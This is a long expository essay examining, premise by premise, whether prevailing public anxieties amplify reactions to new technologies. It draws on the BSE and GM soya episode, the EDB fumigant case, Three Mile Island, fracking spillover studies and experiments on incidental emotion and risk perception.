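# How a society's existing anxieties shape its reaction to the risks of new technology

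## The claim about timing, premise by premise

People often meet a new technology while they are already frightened of something else. On 20 March 1996 the British health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that exposure to BSE, or "mad cow disease", was the most likely explanation for ten cases of CJD, a fatal brain disease, in people under 42 (Hansard, 1996). Two weeks later the European Commission approved a soya bean that the American company Monsanto had genetically modified to survive a herbicide. By November the first cargo from the United States faced protests at Hamburg, as Arthur reported in *US soyabean ship sailing into a storm* (1996).

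Marris, Wynne and colleagues (2002) interviewed European officials and biotechnology companies for *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* and found that many had come to believe the beef scare had turned the public against modified food, although the beef and the beans had no biological connection. More generally, the belief is that a technology's reception (how people first take it up, judge it, report on it and regulate it) depends partly on the fears already in circulation when it arrives. This plausible-sounding belief combines several claims that could be true or false separately.

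### Risk perception

Risk perception is how likely and how bad people judge a harm to be, and how much it worries them. Some researchers leave out the worry. According to *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement*, early health psychology mostly treated risk perception as beliefs about how severe a harm is and how exposed one is to it, and some research programmes counted only the judged probability. The wider definition suits a question about anxious periods because such a period might make people worry more about a harm without changing how likely they think it is.

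Technical risk assessment usually multiplies the probability of a harm by its size. Ordinary judgements of risk do not follow that product closely, and psychologists have tried to find out what else shapes them. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes an early study in which respondents rated 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how new it is, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. Factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces a group of ratings that rise and fall together with a single underlying score, reduced the nine characteristics to a few dimensions, and Slovic (1987), in *Perception of risk*, built his account on two.

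One dimension of perceived risk is dread, which covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly. Nuclear power is the standard example. The other is unfamiliarity, which Slovic called "unknown risk". It covers hazards that are invisible, new, poorly understood by science or slow to cause harm. Gene technology scored near the top on this dimension. Bicycles score low on both, although they kill people every year.

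A new technology is unfamiliar in any decade, so Slovic's dimensions would predict some unease about it even in the calmest years. Modified soya in 1996 was new, invisible in a loaf of bread and hard to avoid, since American harvesters did not separate it from the ordinary crop. A hostile reception is therefore not by itself evidence that an earlier scare played a part. One would have to estimate how much unease the technology's own features predict, then check whether the actual unease was greater. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* provides data for such a baseline in the Basel Risk Norms, for which people rated 1,004 sources of risk, including AI, on nine dimensions of this kind. But the raters were living through the same years as everyone else, so their scores already include whatever the general mood added to their fear of AI.

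### Ambient anxiety

Ambient anxiety is widespread unease caused by something other than the technology in question. Fear of AI therefore cannot count as ambient anxiety when explaining how people reacted to AI, though it could when explaining how they reacted to a new vaccine.

Some people have anxious personalities and worry more than others all their lives, and a survey might well find that they also fear AI more. That finding would not be evidence about timing, because the claim is about what happens when a whole population becomes more worried than it was, and the mix of temperaments in a country changes slowly if at all.

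Distrust of institutions, roughly the belief that the people in charge are incompetent or dishonest, is harder to separate from fear. A calm person can hold it, but in practice the two tend to occur together. In the March 1996 debate, the opposition's health spokeswoman, Harriet Harman, described public confidence as "hanging by a thread" and complained of false reassurance from ministers. A month later, The Spectator (1996) cited a Dr North, who said a full-blown food scare needs a novel and preferably lethal threat, uncertainty about the risk, and the suspicion of a cover-up. Novelty and uncertainty would fit on Slovic's scales, but the suspicion is a judgement about officials and can last long after the fear has gone.

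Sociologists also use the term "moral panic", which Stanley Cohen popularized in the 1970s with a study of the British reaction to mods and rockers. In a moral panic, people come to see a particular group or thing as a threat to social values, and the term usually implies that they overreacted. The term "ambient anxiety" doesn't imply overreaction, and people in the middle of a pandemic, for example, have good reason to be anxious.

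Researchers can roughly measure this kind of unease by asking people the same questions year after year. The polling company Gallup has tracked worry and stress around the world for two decades, according to its *State of the World's Emotional Health* (2026). The previous edition, *State of the World's Emotional Health 2025* (2025), is based on more than 145,000 interviews in 144 countries and areas. In 2024, 39% of adults said they had worried a lot the day before, and 37% reported a lot of stress.

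Those figures describe an anxious period if 2014 is taken as normal, but not if 2019 is. Gallup's *Tracking the World's Emotional Health* reports that negative emotions were far above their levels of a decade earlier but had fallen from their pandemic highs. According to Daily Sabah (2025), which reported on the same survey, worry in 2024 was back at its pre-pandemic level and five percentage points above 2014.

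Consumer sentiment is a more economic measure, and a gloomier one for the United States. The index in the University of Michigan's *Surveys of Consumers* (2025) fell from 71.8 in November 2024 to 51.0 in November 2025. Over the same year, the share of consumers who expected unemployment to rise went from 32% to 69%. Such a series is hard to use to explain the reception of AI because it does not separate causes. If some of those consumers expected AI to put people out of work, the index partly measures the same fear of AI that it is supposed to explain.

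### The five premises

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Anxiety from one source raises the perceived risk of unrelated things.
2. The media, institutions and organised groups turn this into a larger collective reaction.
3. That reaction exceeds what the evidence warranted.
4. The AI systems released since November 2022 met such a period, and people received them differently because of it.
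5. The rules that governments made in that period outlast the anxiety.

Experiments can test the psychological claim that anxiety spreads to unrelated things. A competing claim is that a large worry might crowd out a new one, because people have limited attention. In that case, an anxious year would be a good time to launch something risky.

The main source on how individual unease becomes a collective reaction is *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988), which argues that scientists, agencies, the media and campaign groups strengthen or weaken signals about a risk as they pass them on. In one of its cases, an existing worry influenced the experts themselves. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was dealing with ethylene dibromide, which farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. The public was intensely worried about chemicals in food and groundwater,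 and the agency concentrated on those two pathways, although it knew that leaded petrol was also putting significant amounts of the chemical into the air. Politicians, reporters and the public therefore heard from the start about cancer risks from food and water, but not about the air. The case is good evidence that a prevailing fear can influence a risk assessment, but weaker evidence for the premise as stated, because the fear shifted attention from one exposure to another and did not make every risk seem larger.

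Judging whether a reaction exceeded the evidence requires a standard and depends partly on values. Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is any "true" risk to compare with a socially distorted one. A defender of the premise might cite the European Food Safety Authority's 2010 conclusion that the soya was as safe as its unmodified counterpart, which the European Commission relied on when it renewed the authorisation. But that conclusion was not available to shoppers in 1996, who had the word of official bodies in the same year that ministers' assurances about beef were discredited. One can accept that moods carry over from one issue to another and that newspapers magnify them, and still think that Europeans in 1996 reacted about as strongly as they should have.

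The premise about AI is a counterfactual claim about history. It can't be tested directly, because nobody can repeat OpenAI's November 2022 release of its chatbot ChatGPT in a calmer world, so the available evidence is indirect. *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025), a paper on Latin America, cites research in which people who thought the economy was deteriorating were more likely to see AI as a threat to job security, and other work in which pessimistic income expectations were associated with negative views of AI. These findings are correlations, and the link may not be due to mood. Losing a job is worse when jobs are scarce, so someone who is pessimistic about the economy may have good reason to fear automation. Fear of a virus or a distant war would be a better test of the effect of mood, because neither has much to do with whether software can do someone's work.

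Attitudes, at least, can persist after a scare has ended. *Europeans and biotechnologies in 2010* (Nanowerk, 2010) summarises a European Commission survey in 32 countries. The survey found that the crisis of confidence that followed BSE, contaminated blood and other regulatory failures in the 1990s no longer dominated, but that entrenched views about modified food remained. Laws are different because governments keep them for many reasons, and a law passed during a scare may turn out to be useful. Its survival is grounds for complaint only if fear originally made it stricter than the evidence justified.

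### Feeling, learning and opportunity

Suppose that a troubled period does lead to a hostile reception. It could do so by three routes, which deserve different judgements.

The simplest way an existing anxiety could shape the reaction to a new technology is through feeling. When someone is frightened about beef, the fear affects their next judgement, whatever its subject. Psychologists call an emotion integral when it comes from the thing being judged and incidental when it comes from the surroundings. *How much Fear?* gives the example of the weather, which can sway an unrelated decision. The effect of incidental emotion on the next judgement is called carry-over, and *Incidental Emotions and Hedonic Forecasting* describes a theory in which it lasts until the situation that caused the emotion is resolved. Incidental fear probably affects judgements of risk through what *Risk Perception and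 Affect* calls "risk as feelings", the quick, intuitive reaction to danger as opposed to slower analysis.

Fear that spreads this way is clearly a distortion. Fear about cattle contains no information about beans, and whatever it adds to people's fear of beans would disappear in a calmer year. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* cites research in which reminding people of the cause of their mood weakened its influence on their judgements. Most Britons in the spring of 1996 probably already knew why they were worried, so the effect may have been weak then.

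A scare can also teach people something. The European Environment Agency's account of BSE observes that Britain's agriculture ministry had to promote the economic interests of farmers and the food industry while also protecting the public from hazards in food, and argues that it failed at both. The same ministry answered for the soya in Parliament. In Hansard's *soya beans*, Angela Browning, one of its ministers, tells an MP about the marketing consent of May 1996. A shopper who concluded from BSE that this ministry's assurances were worth little had learned something relevant to the soya, and was not confusing a cattle disease with genetic modification.

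This is close to what Marris and colleagues heard in 55 focus groups held in five European countries between 1998 and 2000. Participants often brought up BSE as a typical example of how regulators and companies behave, and they expected the same behaviour over modified food. The project's full report, known as PABE, disputes the popular story that BSE destroyed an earlier trust, because participants named many other affairs and described official conduct in each as ordinary. If the participants were right, the beef scare was one more case among many, and its timing mattered less than officials supposed. The focus groups cannot settle whether they were right, because the researchers held none before 1996 and so had no earlier level of trust to compare with. Also, people in a discussion group give reasons, so a mood that had influenced their judgement would be unlikely to appear in the transcript.

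People can learn the wrong lesson, for instance by concluding from one ministry's failure that no regulator anywhere is competent. But because that is a mistake in reasoning, others can argue against it, which they can't do with a mood.

Opportunity means that campaigners, reporters and politicians who already have a case to make find a readier audience, even if nobody judges the risk differently. In late November 1996 Greenpeace activists locked themselves to the dock gates at Liverpool to stop the first direct shipment of the beans to Britain. Their press release, reposted by the activist website McSpotlight (1996), objected that the beans would reach consumers unlabelled and might harm the environment. It did not mention beef, but after that spring's beef scare the activists hardly needed to. Political scientists use the phrase "political opportunity structure" for the conditions that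 make a political system more or less open to such challengers. The concept is one of the themes of *Synchronised national publics as functional equivalent of an integrated European public* (Seifert, 2006), which examines how several EU countries went through such controversies at almost the same time.

Whether opportunity distorts the public's reaction depends on whether the complaint is sound. A public newly willing to listen may believe a false alarm, or it may take up a fair complaint that it ignored when times were good. The complaint about labels had some merit apart from its timing. According to Midgley, in *Unnaturally concerned*, shoppers had seemed unconcerned by the first modified cheese and tomato paste, and the dispute reached the headlines when it emerged that modified soya was entering the food chain unlabelled. In France, Marris found in *Swings and roundabouts* (2000), there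 was essentially no public debate until the first modified soya and maize arrived from the United States in the winter of 1996–97. Both accounts fit the idea that the beef scare had primed people to object, but they fit equally well with the simpler explanation that people objected when the imports arrived.

The routes should have different effects. Carried-over fear should spread to things unrelated to the original scare and fade as the mood lifts, whereas a lesson about regulators should apply to whatever those regulators oversee and last until they behave differently. If campaigners were exploiting an opportunity, hostility should be greatest where they were most active. Marris and colleagues were surprised to find that the arguments people used hardly differed among the five countries, or between September 1998 and October 1999, although the public controversy was much fiercer in some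 countries and grew sharply in Britain and France. Campaigns may still have determined what supermarkets stocked and what governments allowed, since retailers and ministers can give in to pressure before public opinion changes.

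## How a society amplifies or mutes a risk

An anxious period affects how a technology fares only if many people and organisations pass the worry on, and they can also play it down. Kasperson and colleagues devised the social amplification of risk framework to describe both outcomes. They wanted to know why hazards that experts rate as minor sometimes cause an uproar, while radon gas in houses, smoking and driving without a seat belt attract little interest.

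One of their examples of an uproar was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They thought the escaped radioactivity was unlikely to kill anyone. Yet the accident devastated the company that owned the plant and brought the whole industry stricter rules and more public opposition.

### From an event to a reaction

The word "amplification" comes from communications theory, where it covers both strengthening and weakening a signal. A transmitter receives a message from a source, interprets it, and sends on a new version that stresses some parts and drops others. The message can change both when the transmitter interprets it and when the transmitter rewrites it. Kasperson and colleagues use the term "amplification station" for any person or group that passes on news of a risk in this way. These stations include scientists who assess the hazard, regulators, newspapers,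 campaign groups, opinion leaders and circles of friends.

The process starts with a risk event, such as an accident or the discovery of a pollutant in a well. Signals from the event reach people through direct experience or someone else's account. At each point along the way, people let only some of the signals through, work out what they mean, and draw conclusions, often by rule of thumb. They attach values to those conclusions, compare their interpretation with those of friends and colleagues, decide whether to tolerate the risk, and act or do nothing.

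Four properties of the information about a risk influence how much society amplifies it. The first is volume. A flood of stories can raise concern even if the coverage is balanced because, as the physicist Alvin Weinberg put it, "unscaring" people is much harder than scaring them. The second is dispute, since experts who argue in public make people doubt that anyone understands the hazard. The third is dramatization. During the Three Mile Island accident, reports that a hydrogen bubble might blow the head off the reactor within two days increased fear. The fourth is symbolic connotation, as when people call a waste facility a "dump".

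The public then has to respond, and the authors propose four mechanisms that shape the response:

- **Heuristics and values.** People simplify, because nobody can weigh every risk in daily life, and their values determine which risks they think important.
- **Group relations.** Once a risk becomes an issue in a political campaign or a quarrel between groups, people take sides and may hold their position against new evidence.
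- **Signal value.** An event matters more if it seems to reveal dangers still to come.
- **Stigma.** A place or product acquires a bad image, and people avoid it.

Signal value explains why an accident's death toll is a poor guide to the public's reaction. *Radioactive Wastes and the Social Amplification of Risk*, an earlier paper by Kasperson, Emel and colleagues, reproduces a list of imaginary accidents by Slovic and two co-authors. A bus that skids on ice and kills 27 people has low information value because everyone already knows that buses crash. But ten deaths from a mysterious illness among workers handling recombinant DNA have high information value, because they suggest that nobody understands the technology.

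The reaction has consequences of its own, called ripples. For example, Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. French makers of the same cheese were pleased at first, but then worldwide consumption fell by more than 25% for every producer, including them. Ripples can also be new regulations, higher insurance costs, protests or distrust of other technologies, and people may react to these in turn.

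### Ethylene dibromide in food, water and air

Kasperson and colleagues used the case of ethylene dibromide (EDB), a fumigant, to show how public concern can influence a risk assessment. They drew on a study by Harold Sharlin for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The published version, *EDB* (Sharlin, 1986), compared what the agency said about the chemical with what reached the public through television and newspapers.

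According to *Ethylene Dibromide*, a report for Congress (Simpson, 1984), EDB had been sold as an insecticide since 1946. In 1956 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) exempted it from residue limits because the available evidence suggested that it would dissipate before anyone ate the food. By 1973 several studies had found that it caused cancer in test animals, and the FDA knew of them. Yet the EPA did not propose cancelling many of its uses until December 1980, or order a halt to soil fumigation with it until September 1983. A 1984 article in *Science*, reprinted by the Congressional Research Service (1985), attributed part of the delay to industry, which had objected at every step. The risk signal thus stayed weak for about a decade despite solid evidence from animals.

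This changed when people discovered EDB where they did not expect it. It turned up in Georgia's groundwater in March 1982 and later in groundwater in Florida, California and Hawaii. Florida began testing food in September 1983, and by 20 December it had banned grain products containing more than one part per billion, the smallest amount it could detect. Muffin mixes and grits disappeared from the shelves. On 3 February 1984 the EPA suspended the use of EDB on grain and recommended limits of 900 parts per billion in raw grain, 150 in flour and mixes, and 30 in food ready to eat.

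By then, the EPA had already filtered the information about EDB's risks. Simpson reports that about 230 million pounds of EDB a year went into leaded petrol and about 20 million into pesticides. Yet the EPA set no standard for exposure from petrol, which it called insignificant compared with exposure from agriculture. New York State included a significant contribution from the air in its own assessment and estimated a much higher total risk.

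Greenberg (2011), a chemist who sat on the panel that advised New Jersey, gives the panel's estimates in *Pulling EDB-contaminated foods off supermarket shelves*. The panel estimated extra cancer deaths per million people over a 70-year lifetime, assuming that all the grain and citrus people ate contained EDB at a given level.

| EDB in ready-to-eat food (parts per billion) | Risk from food | Risk from air |
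|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 80 |
| 5 | 33 | 80 |
| 30 | 190 | 80 |

Food at the EPA's limit was more dangerous than the air, but most food was far below that limit. Greenberg reports that a limit of one part per billion would have removed only about 11% of ready-to-eat products, so for many people the air was probably the greater source of risk. This supports the claim that the agency neglected an important pathway, though little was known in 1984 about whether inhaling EDB was more or less harmful than swallowing it. The attention to groundwater is easier to defend, because the EPA estimated that drinking water containing a tenth of a part per billion would cause 150 extra cancers per million people, nearly twice New Jersey's figure for air.

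People openly disagreed about what the risk signals meant. The EPA had to use studies of animals given high doses to estimate the risk to people exposed to tiny ones. The Cato Institute's *EDB and the Marigold Option* criticized the agency for assuming a straight-line relation between dose and cancer across a 250,000-fold range, when data existed on workers whose doses had been thousands of times those of consumers. Grocery manufacturers thought the estimated risks were too high, while some health professionals thought they were too low, especially for children. The states then set different limits. Massachusetts allowed one part per billion in any food and New York allowed ten in food ready to eat, so a muffin could be legal in New York but illegal in Massachusetts.

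Values also shaped the reaction. Several states allowed no EDB in baby food, although New Jersey's first tests of baby food had found none. The discovery of residues also had high signal value, because it showed that the assumption behind the 1956 exemption was wrong. Stigma probably explains why the food that shops removed did not go to malnourished people. Greenberg thinks one could readily argue that malnutrition was far more dangerous than the residues, but that giving them the food would almost certainly have been politically impossible.

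The ripple effects extended to markets and perhaps to other chemicals. Johnson (1988), in *Economic costs of misinforming about risk*, analysed how consumers responded to the news reports and showed that the market disruption can be quantified. In January 1984 Canada suspended EDB as a grain fumigant, along with four other chemicals. Suspending the other four may have been a ripple effect, or simply a response to their hazards. American users first replaced EDB with methyl bromide, which later proved to damage the ozone layer.

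In explaining the reaction to EDB, Kasperson and colleagues emphasise the intense concern about chemical contamination at the time. Powell (1996), in *The 1983-84 Suspensions of EDB Under FIFRA and the 1989 Asbestos Ban*, offers a different explanation. Data from outside the EPA caused the alarm, and the agency could not calm it because a senior official had earlier manipulated scientific data to spare industry from regulation. If Powell is right, distrust of the EPA explains some of what Kasperson and colleagues attribute to a general atmosphere. The two explanations are compatible, but the case doesn't show how much each contributed. It is also a fairly easy test of the idea that old fears shape new ones, since people who worry about chemicals in their food have an obvious reason to worry about EDB in muffins.

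### Where an existing fear comes in

The framework has no separate variable for background anxiety. It comes closest when it suggests that heavy coverage mobilizes "latent fears" and reminds people of earlier accidents and management failures. Under the framework, disputes among experts should also increase concern if the public already fears the risk. But these passages mostly concern fear of the hazard in the news, such as long-standing unease about reactors when a reactor accident is reported, rather than anxiety carried over from an unrelated source.

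The EDB case shows that the people who assess a risk can also amplify or mute it by choosing which parts to examine. An unrelated scare could presumably influence that choice if it changed what regulators felt pressure to examine. It could also draw attention away from a new technology, since repeated stories about one problem distract from others, as the authors observe.

Around the turn of the century, several British government bodies funded studies of social amplification. The studies suggest, according to a 2002 summary by the Environment Agency, that people make sense of a hazard from new technology by comparing it with what they already know. Similarly, the media quickly frame a new risk story with a template from earlier ones. A reporter who has spent a year covering false reassurances about beef can use that template for the next food story, though it may fit badly. The reporter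 doesn't need to be anxious to do this, only to remember the earlier story and notice a resemblance, so the process is closer to learning from experience than to a mood.

### From one technology to another

If ripples from a scare about one technology reach unrelated technologies, the scare can add to the anxieties that shape how people judge them. Kasperson and colleagues conjectured in 1988 that Three Mile Island "may even have increased public concerns" about chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering, but they cited no evidence for this. Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, was still tentative, writing that ripples may even affect unrelated technologies or institutions.

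Polls from the time give some reason to doubt a large effect. Resources for the Future's *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island* tracks responses to a Harris poll question about building more nuclear plants in the United States. Supporters led opponents by 26 percentage points before the accident and by one point shortly after it. The lead recovered to 19 points in August as the accident left the headlines, shrank again when an official commission reported in October, and stood at 12 points in January 1980. The share of Americans who called nuclear plants "not so safe" was only two points higher just after the accident than in the previous October.

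According to Resources for the Future's *The accident heard around the world*, opposition to nuclear power grew considerably in Canada and Sweden after the accident, but hardly changed in Japan or West Germany and may even have fallen in France. An accident with such a modest or variable effect on opinion about reactors probably did little lasting damage to the public's view of genetic engineering. These polls can't rule out a smaller or briefer effect, because they asked about nuclear power, not genes or chemicals.

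Better evidence for the general idea comes from fracking, in which companies fracture underground rock to release oil or gas. In 2018 researchers held workshops in Cardiff and Norfolk about ways of removing carbon dioxide from the air. According to the UK Energy Research Centre's *Fracking may have impacted public trust in new technologies*, participants often brought up fracking, although the organisers never mentioned it and the nearest drilling was hundreds of miles away. Cox and her co-authors analysed the transcripts and found that participants often said "but they told us it was safe", and that this made people doubt similar assurances about carbon removal.

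A later study tested the spread more directly, with a nationally representative British survey and focus groups in South Wales. UKERC's *Fracking controversy ‘spills over’ to other technologies* (2023) reports that some people spontaneously connected fracking with deep geothermal energy, which also involves drilling. When researchers prompted respondents to think about fracking, the share whose view of geothermal worsened rose to nearly half. Most participants still accepted geothermal energy on certain conditions.

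The researchers also asked about hydrogen made by electrolysis. Nobody spontaneously linked it to fracking, and when prompted, people felt more positive about hydrogen because it seemed different. If fracking had merely put people in a worse mood about technology, they should have felt worse about hydrogen too. Instead, they seem to have judged one drilling project by another and drawn a lesson about official promises. This gives little support to the idea that a scare makes everything seem riskier.

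### Objections to the framework

A common complaint is that the framework cannot be tested. Stations are said to have amplified the signal if a public outcry follows an accident and attenuated it if none does, so any outcome fits and the framework seems to explain events only after they have happened. In *The social amplification of risk framework*, Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022) reviewed the research since 2003 and largely accepted this description, but disputed that it was a defect. They call the framework a structure for organising evidence and generating hypotheses, not a predictive theory. One study in their review, on the American opioid crisis, found the framework useful for understanding why the public response stayed muted before 2011, but found that it could not be used to judge whether society's response was appropriate.

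This reply is reasonable, but a structure for organising evidence cannot itself be evidence that institutions enlarge fears. Showing that requires tests of particular steps, and a few exist. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain, and the risk they described grew as the message moved from person to person. According to the 2022 review, messages also became shorter and less accurate along chains of ten people. *The media and genetically modified foods* reports that perceived risk in Britain rose and fell with coverage in 1999, much as the framework would suggest. The British research programme came closest to making a claim that could be proved wrong. In the Environment Agency's summary, a risk story reaches a turning point only if it touches the self-interest of many people, gives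 them someone to blame and provokes an emotion such as fear.

Another objection is that the framework has no baseline for judging whether a signal has been amplified. The sociologists Arie Rip and Steve Rayner raised this as soon as the framework appeared. The James Hutton Institute's *It was like the Titanic*, an essay that revives their criticisms, uses the Zika virus as an example: a researcher can count how often people mention Zika on Twitter, but can't determine how many mentions are too many. Without a baseline, calling a response amplified may just be a way of siding with experts against the public. Kasperson and colleagues would answer that they never believed in a "true" risk underneath the social one. Yet their original puzzle compares public reactions with expert assessments, and their electronic metaphor suggests an original signal at the correct volume.

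Rayner also objected to mixing the metaphors of amplifiers and ponds. As the essay explains, amplification sometimes means that people talk more about a risk and sometimes that the risk has more consequences. The two don't always increase together. A danger may do more damage because nobody talks about it, as with the fire risk at Grenfell Tower in London.

Busby and Duckett (2012), in *Social risk amplification as an attribution*, try to avoid the benchmark problem by treating amplification as something people accuse one another of when they try to explain why they respond differently to the same hazard. A ministry may accuse newspapers of exaggerating, while campaigners accuse the ministry of playing down the danger. A researcher can study these accusations without deciding who is right. This is a sensible way to study a controversy, but it can't by itself show whether an anxious society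 overreacted, which is what critics of anxious societies usually want to know.

The framework's picture of the audience has also drawn criticism. *Social amplification of risk* (2001), a report from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, analysed newspaper and television coverage of risk from the first half of 1999 and studied how people interpreted it. It concluded that people combine media reports with personal experience and other knowledge, and use the media in sophisticated ways. It found the framework useful for raising questions but inadequate for explaining how the media and their audiences affect each other. The framework does count every recipient as a station that can strengthen or weaken the message, but its idea of a signal travelling from source to receiver makes it easy to overlook people who go looking for information, or who laugh at what they find.

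Social media make that omission harder to excuse, since the same person can read, judge and broadcast a warning within a minute. They also add a new kind of station, the software that ranks posts. The 2022 review notes that platforms can profit from outrage, and it asks whether amplification is still "social" when an engineer's ranking rule determines what people see. Another study in the review found that social media could amplify a risk for one audience while attenuating it for another. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* cites Wardman and Löfstedt's point that a message that spreads further does not necessarily produce greater amplification. The number of posts about a risk is therefore weak evidence that a whole society has become more afraid.

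### What happens to the second premise

Good evidence shows that institutions and the media can enlarge individual anxiety. The combined response of newspapers, state governments and grocers to traces of a fumigant emptied grocery shelves. In the chain experiment, a risk came to seem greater as people told one another about it, even without newspapers.

Existing anxieties do not always determine how a society reacts to a risk. American regulators had evidence against the pesticide EDB for ten years before most shoppers heard of it, and industry helped slow the response. An anxious public does not always amplify a risk either. In one experiment described in the 2022 review, people under stress reported less concern about a hypothetical risk and played it down when they told others about it.

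The evidence supports the narrower claim that existing worries help determine which hazards, and which parts of a hazard, institutions choose to examine and publicise, as they did with EDB. To show that an earlier scare affected how another technology was received, a researcher would have to find particular regulators, editors or campaigners who treated the technology differently because of that scare.

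## Whether anxiety carries over to unrelated risks

The first premise is that anxiety from one source raises the perceived risk of unrelated things. The fracking studies count against it, because alarm about drilling did not spread to hydrogen. The premise has more support from experiments in which psychologists changed people's moods and then asked them about risks.

### A death in the news

Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky published the four classic experiments, with 557 participants in all, in *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983). Some participants read a short news report of one person's death, and everyone then estimated how common various risks were. Those who read the report gave higher estimates for many of the risks. A cheerful story that mentioned no danger lowered the estimates by a similar amount.

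The researchers had expected the effect to depend on similarity. For example, reading about a fatal fire might raise someone's estimate for fires a lot, for other accidents somewhat, and for stomach cancer hardly at all. But estimates rose no more for similar risks than for unrelated ones. This is the main reason to think mood was responsible. One death in a fire is weak evidence about fires and no evidence about cancer, so people who raised both estimates equally were probably not reasoning from the story.

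It is less clear how much a higher estimate matters, because people have only a loose idea of death tolls and can change their estimates a great deal without becoming much more worried. In *How do People Judge Risk?*, Efendić (2021) asked 143 Americans how many people in the United States die each year from 11 causes. The median guess for homicide was 145,000, compared with an official count of about 19,000. For heart attacks, the median guess was 10,000, compared with a count of about 112,000.

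Later experiments have mostly found an effect in the same direction as Johnson and Tversky did. *The Affective Bases of Risk Perception* reports one in which an unrelated stressful task raised participants' blood pressure. They then rated a risky situation as more stressful, which led them to see it as more dangerous. *The Influencing Mechanism of Incidental Emotions on Risk Perception* describes an experiment that recorded the brain's electrical responses. People in a negative mood overestimated risk, while people in a positive mood judged it more precisely. The recordings help to identify which stage of judgement mood affects, but they can't show whether the effect matters outside a laboratory.

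### One feeling for risk and benefit

The affect heuristic is the usual explanation for why a mood would affect an unrelated judgement. It is a mental shortcut in which people judge a thing by their overall feeling about it instead of weighing its risks and benefits separately. If part of that feeling comes from a bad week, they may mistake it for a reaction to the thing itself.

Psychologists proposed the shortcut to explain why people who think a technology is risky also tend to think it has few benefits. Among real technologies, risk and benefit are either unrelated or tend to increase together, since people have little reason to keep using something both dangerous and useless. Finucane (2000) and her co-authors suggested that people's opinions of risk and benefit both come from one feeling. On their account, people who learn that nuclear power is more dangerous than they thought feel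 worse about it, and therefore conclude that it is less useful too.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the main experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives from 1 to 10. They then read a text about either the risks or the benefits, and rated both again. Ratings of the benefits fell by about 1.0 point when the text made the risks sound high, and rose by about 0.7 when it made them sound low. Texts that praised the benefits lowered the perceived risk by about 0.6. The theory predicts that texts playing down the benefits should raise the perceived risk, but they did not.

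As the authors point out, neither their results nor the original ones prove that feeling produces the link. Participants may understand "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". Memory might also explain some judgements of risk. In his 2021 experiment, Efendić asked participants to think of either two or eight people they knew of who had died from a given cause, and sometimes showed them an unpleasant picture, such as a car crash. Asking for eight people instead of two raised their estimates more than the pictures did. But the pictures were a weak test of emotion, since they made people feel only about one point worse on a 100-point scale.

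In an anxious period, such as after a food scare, almost anything could seem riskier if people judge risks by how they feel. If they judge by what they remember, the scare should mainly affect how they see things that remind them of it, such as another unfamiliar ingredient.

The replication by Efendic and colleagues also measured incidental mood, by asking the American half of the sample how pleasant they felt at that moment. The link between risk and benefit was stronger among people in more pleasant moods, whereas earlier research they cite had found a stronger link among people in bad moods. The disagreement isn't very informative, because few participants felt bad and the researchers measured moods without trying to change them. So although the replication is good evidence that people link risk and benefit in their minds, it is hardly any evidence that background anxiety makes technologies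 seem riskier.

### Fear and anger

Johnson and Tversky distinguished only good moods from bad ones. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner argued in 2000 and 2001 that this was too crude, and proposed appraisal-tendency theory. According to the theory, each emotion involves a particular view of the situation that caused it, and people carry that view over to the next thing they judge. Fear involves uncertainty and a lack of control, so frightened people should see more risk elsewhere. Anger is just as unpleasant, but it involves a sense of certainty and control, so angry people should see less risk, much as happy people do.

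If this is right, anxious periods may have mixed effects, because public crises usually make people angry as well as afraid. Many Britons in 1996 were presumably furious with ministers over beef. Their anger should have partly offset the effect of their fear on how risky other things seemed, even if it made them keener to see somebody punished.

Lerner and her colleagues tested the theory after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003) reports their experiment with a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88, who took part at home that November. The researchers randomly assigned people to an anger, fear or sadness group and asked them to write about what in the attacks made them feel that emotion most strongly. Each group then saw a picture and heard a recording chosen to strengthen the emotion. The anger group's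 material showed people in an Arab country celebrating the attacks, and the fear group's warned of anthrax and bioterrorism.

Participants then estimated the chances of various events over the next 12 months. Fear raised their estimates and made them plan more precautions, while anger did the opposite. Emotions that people felt before the experiment showed the same pattern. ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003) reported that angry people also supported tougher policies than frightened people did.

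This is good evidence that fear and anger can affect risk judgements differently, but weak evidence that they carry over to unrelated risks. The emotions and most of the risks were about terrorism, so for those risks the emotion was integral rather than incidental. The fear materials also contained information. Hearing a warning about anthrax gives people a reason, apart from any feeling, to raise their estimate of their chance of taking antibiotics against it, which was one of the events on the list.

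### Near the World Trade Center

The same survey provides more direct evidence on unrelated risks. Five of the events in it concerned terrorism, such as being hurt in an attack or travelling less than usual. Three were routine: catching flu, being the victim of some other violent crime, and dying from any cause. *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) compared people who lived within 100 miles of the site with those who lived further away.

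On average, people near the site put their chance of being hurt in a terrorist attack within a year at 31%, compared with 20% among people further away. Both figures are far too high, partly because many respondents answered "50%", which often means "I don't know". For the routine risks, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups and concluded that there was "no spillover", citing Johnson and Tversky as the contrasting result.

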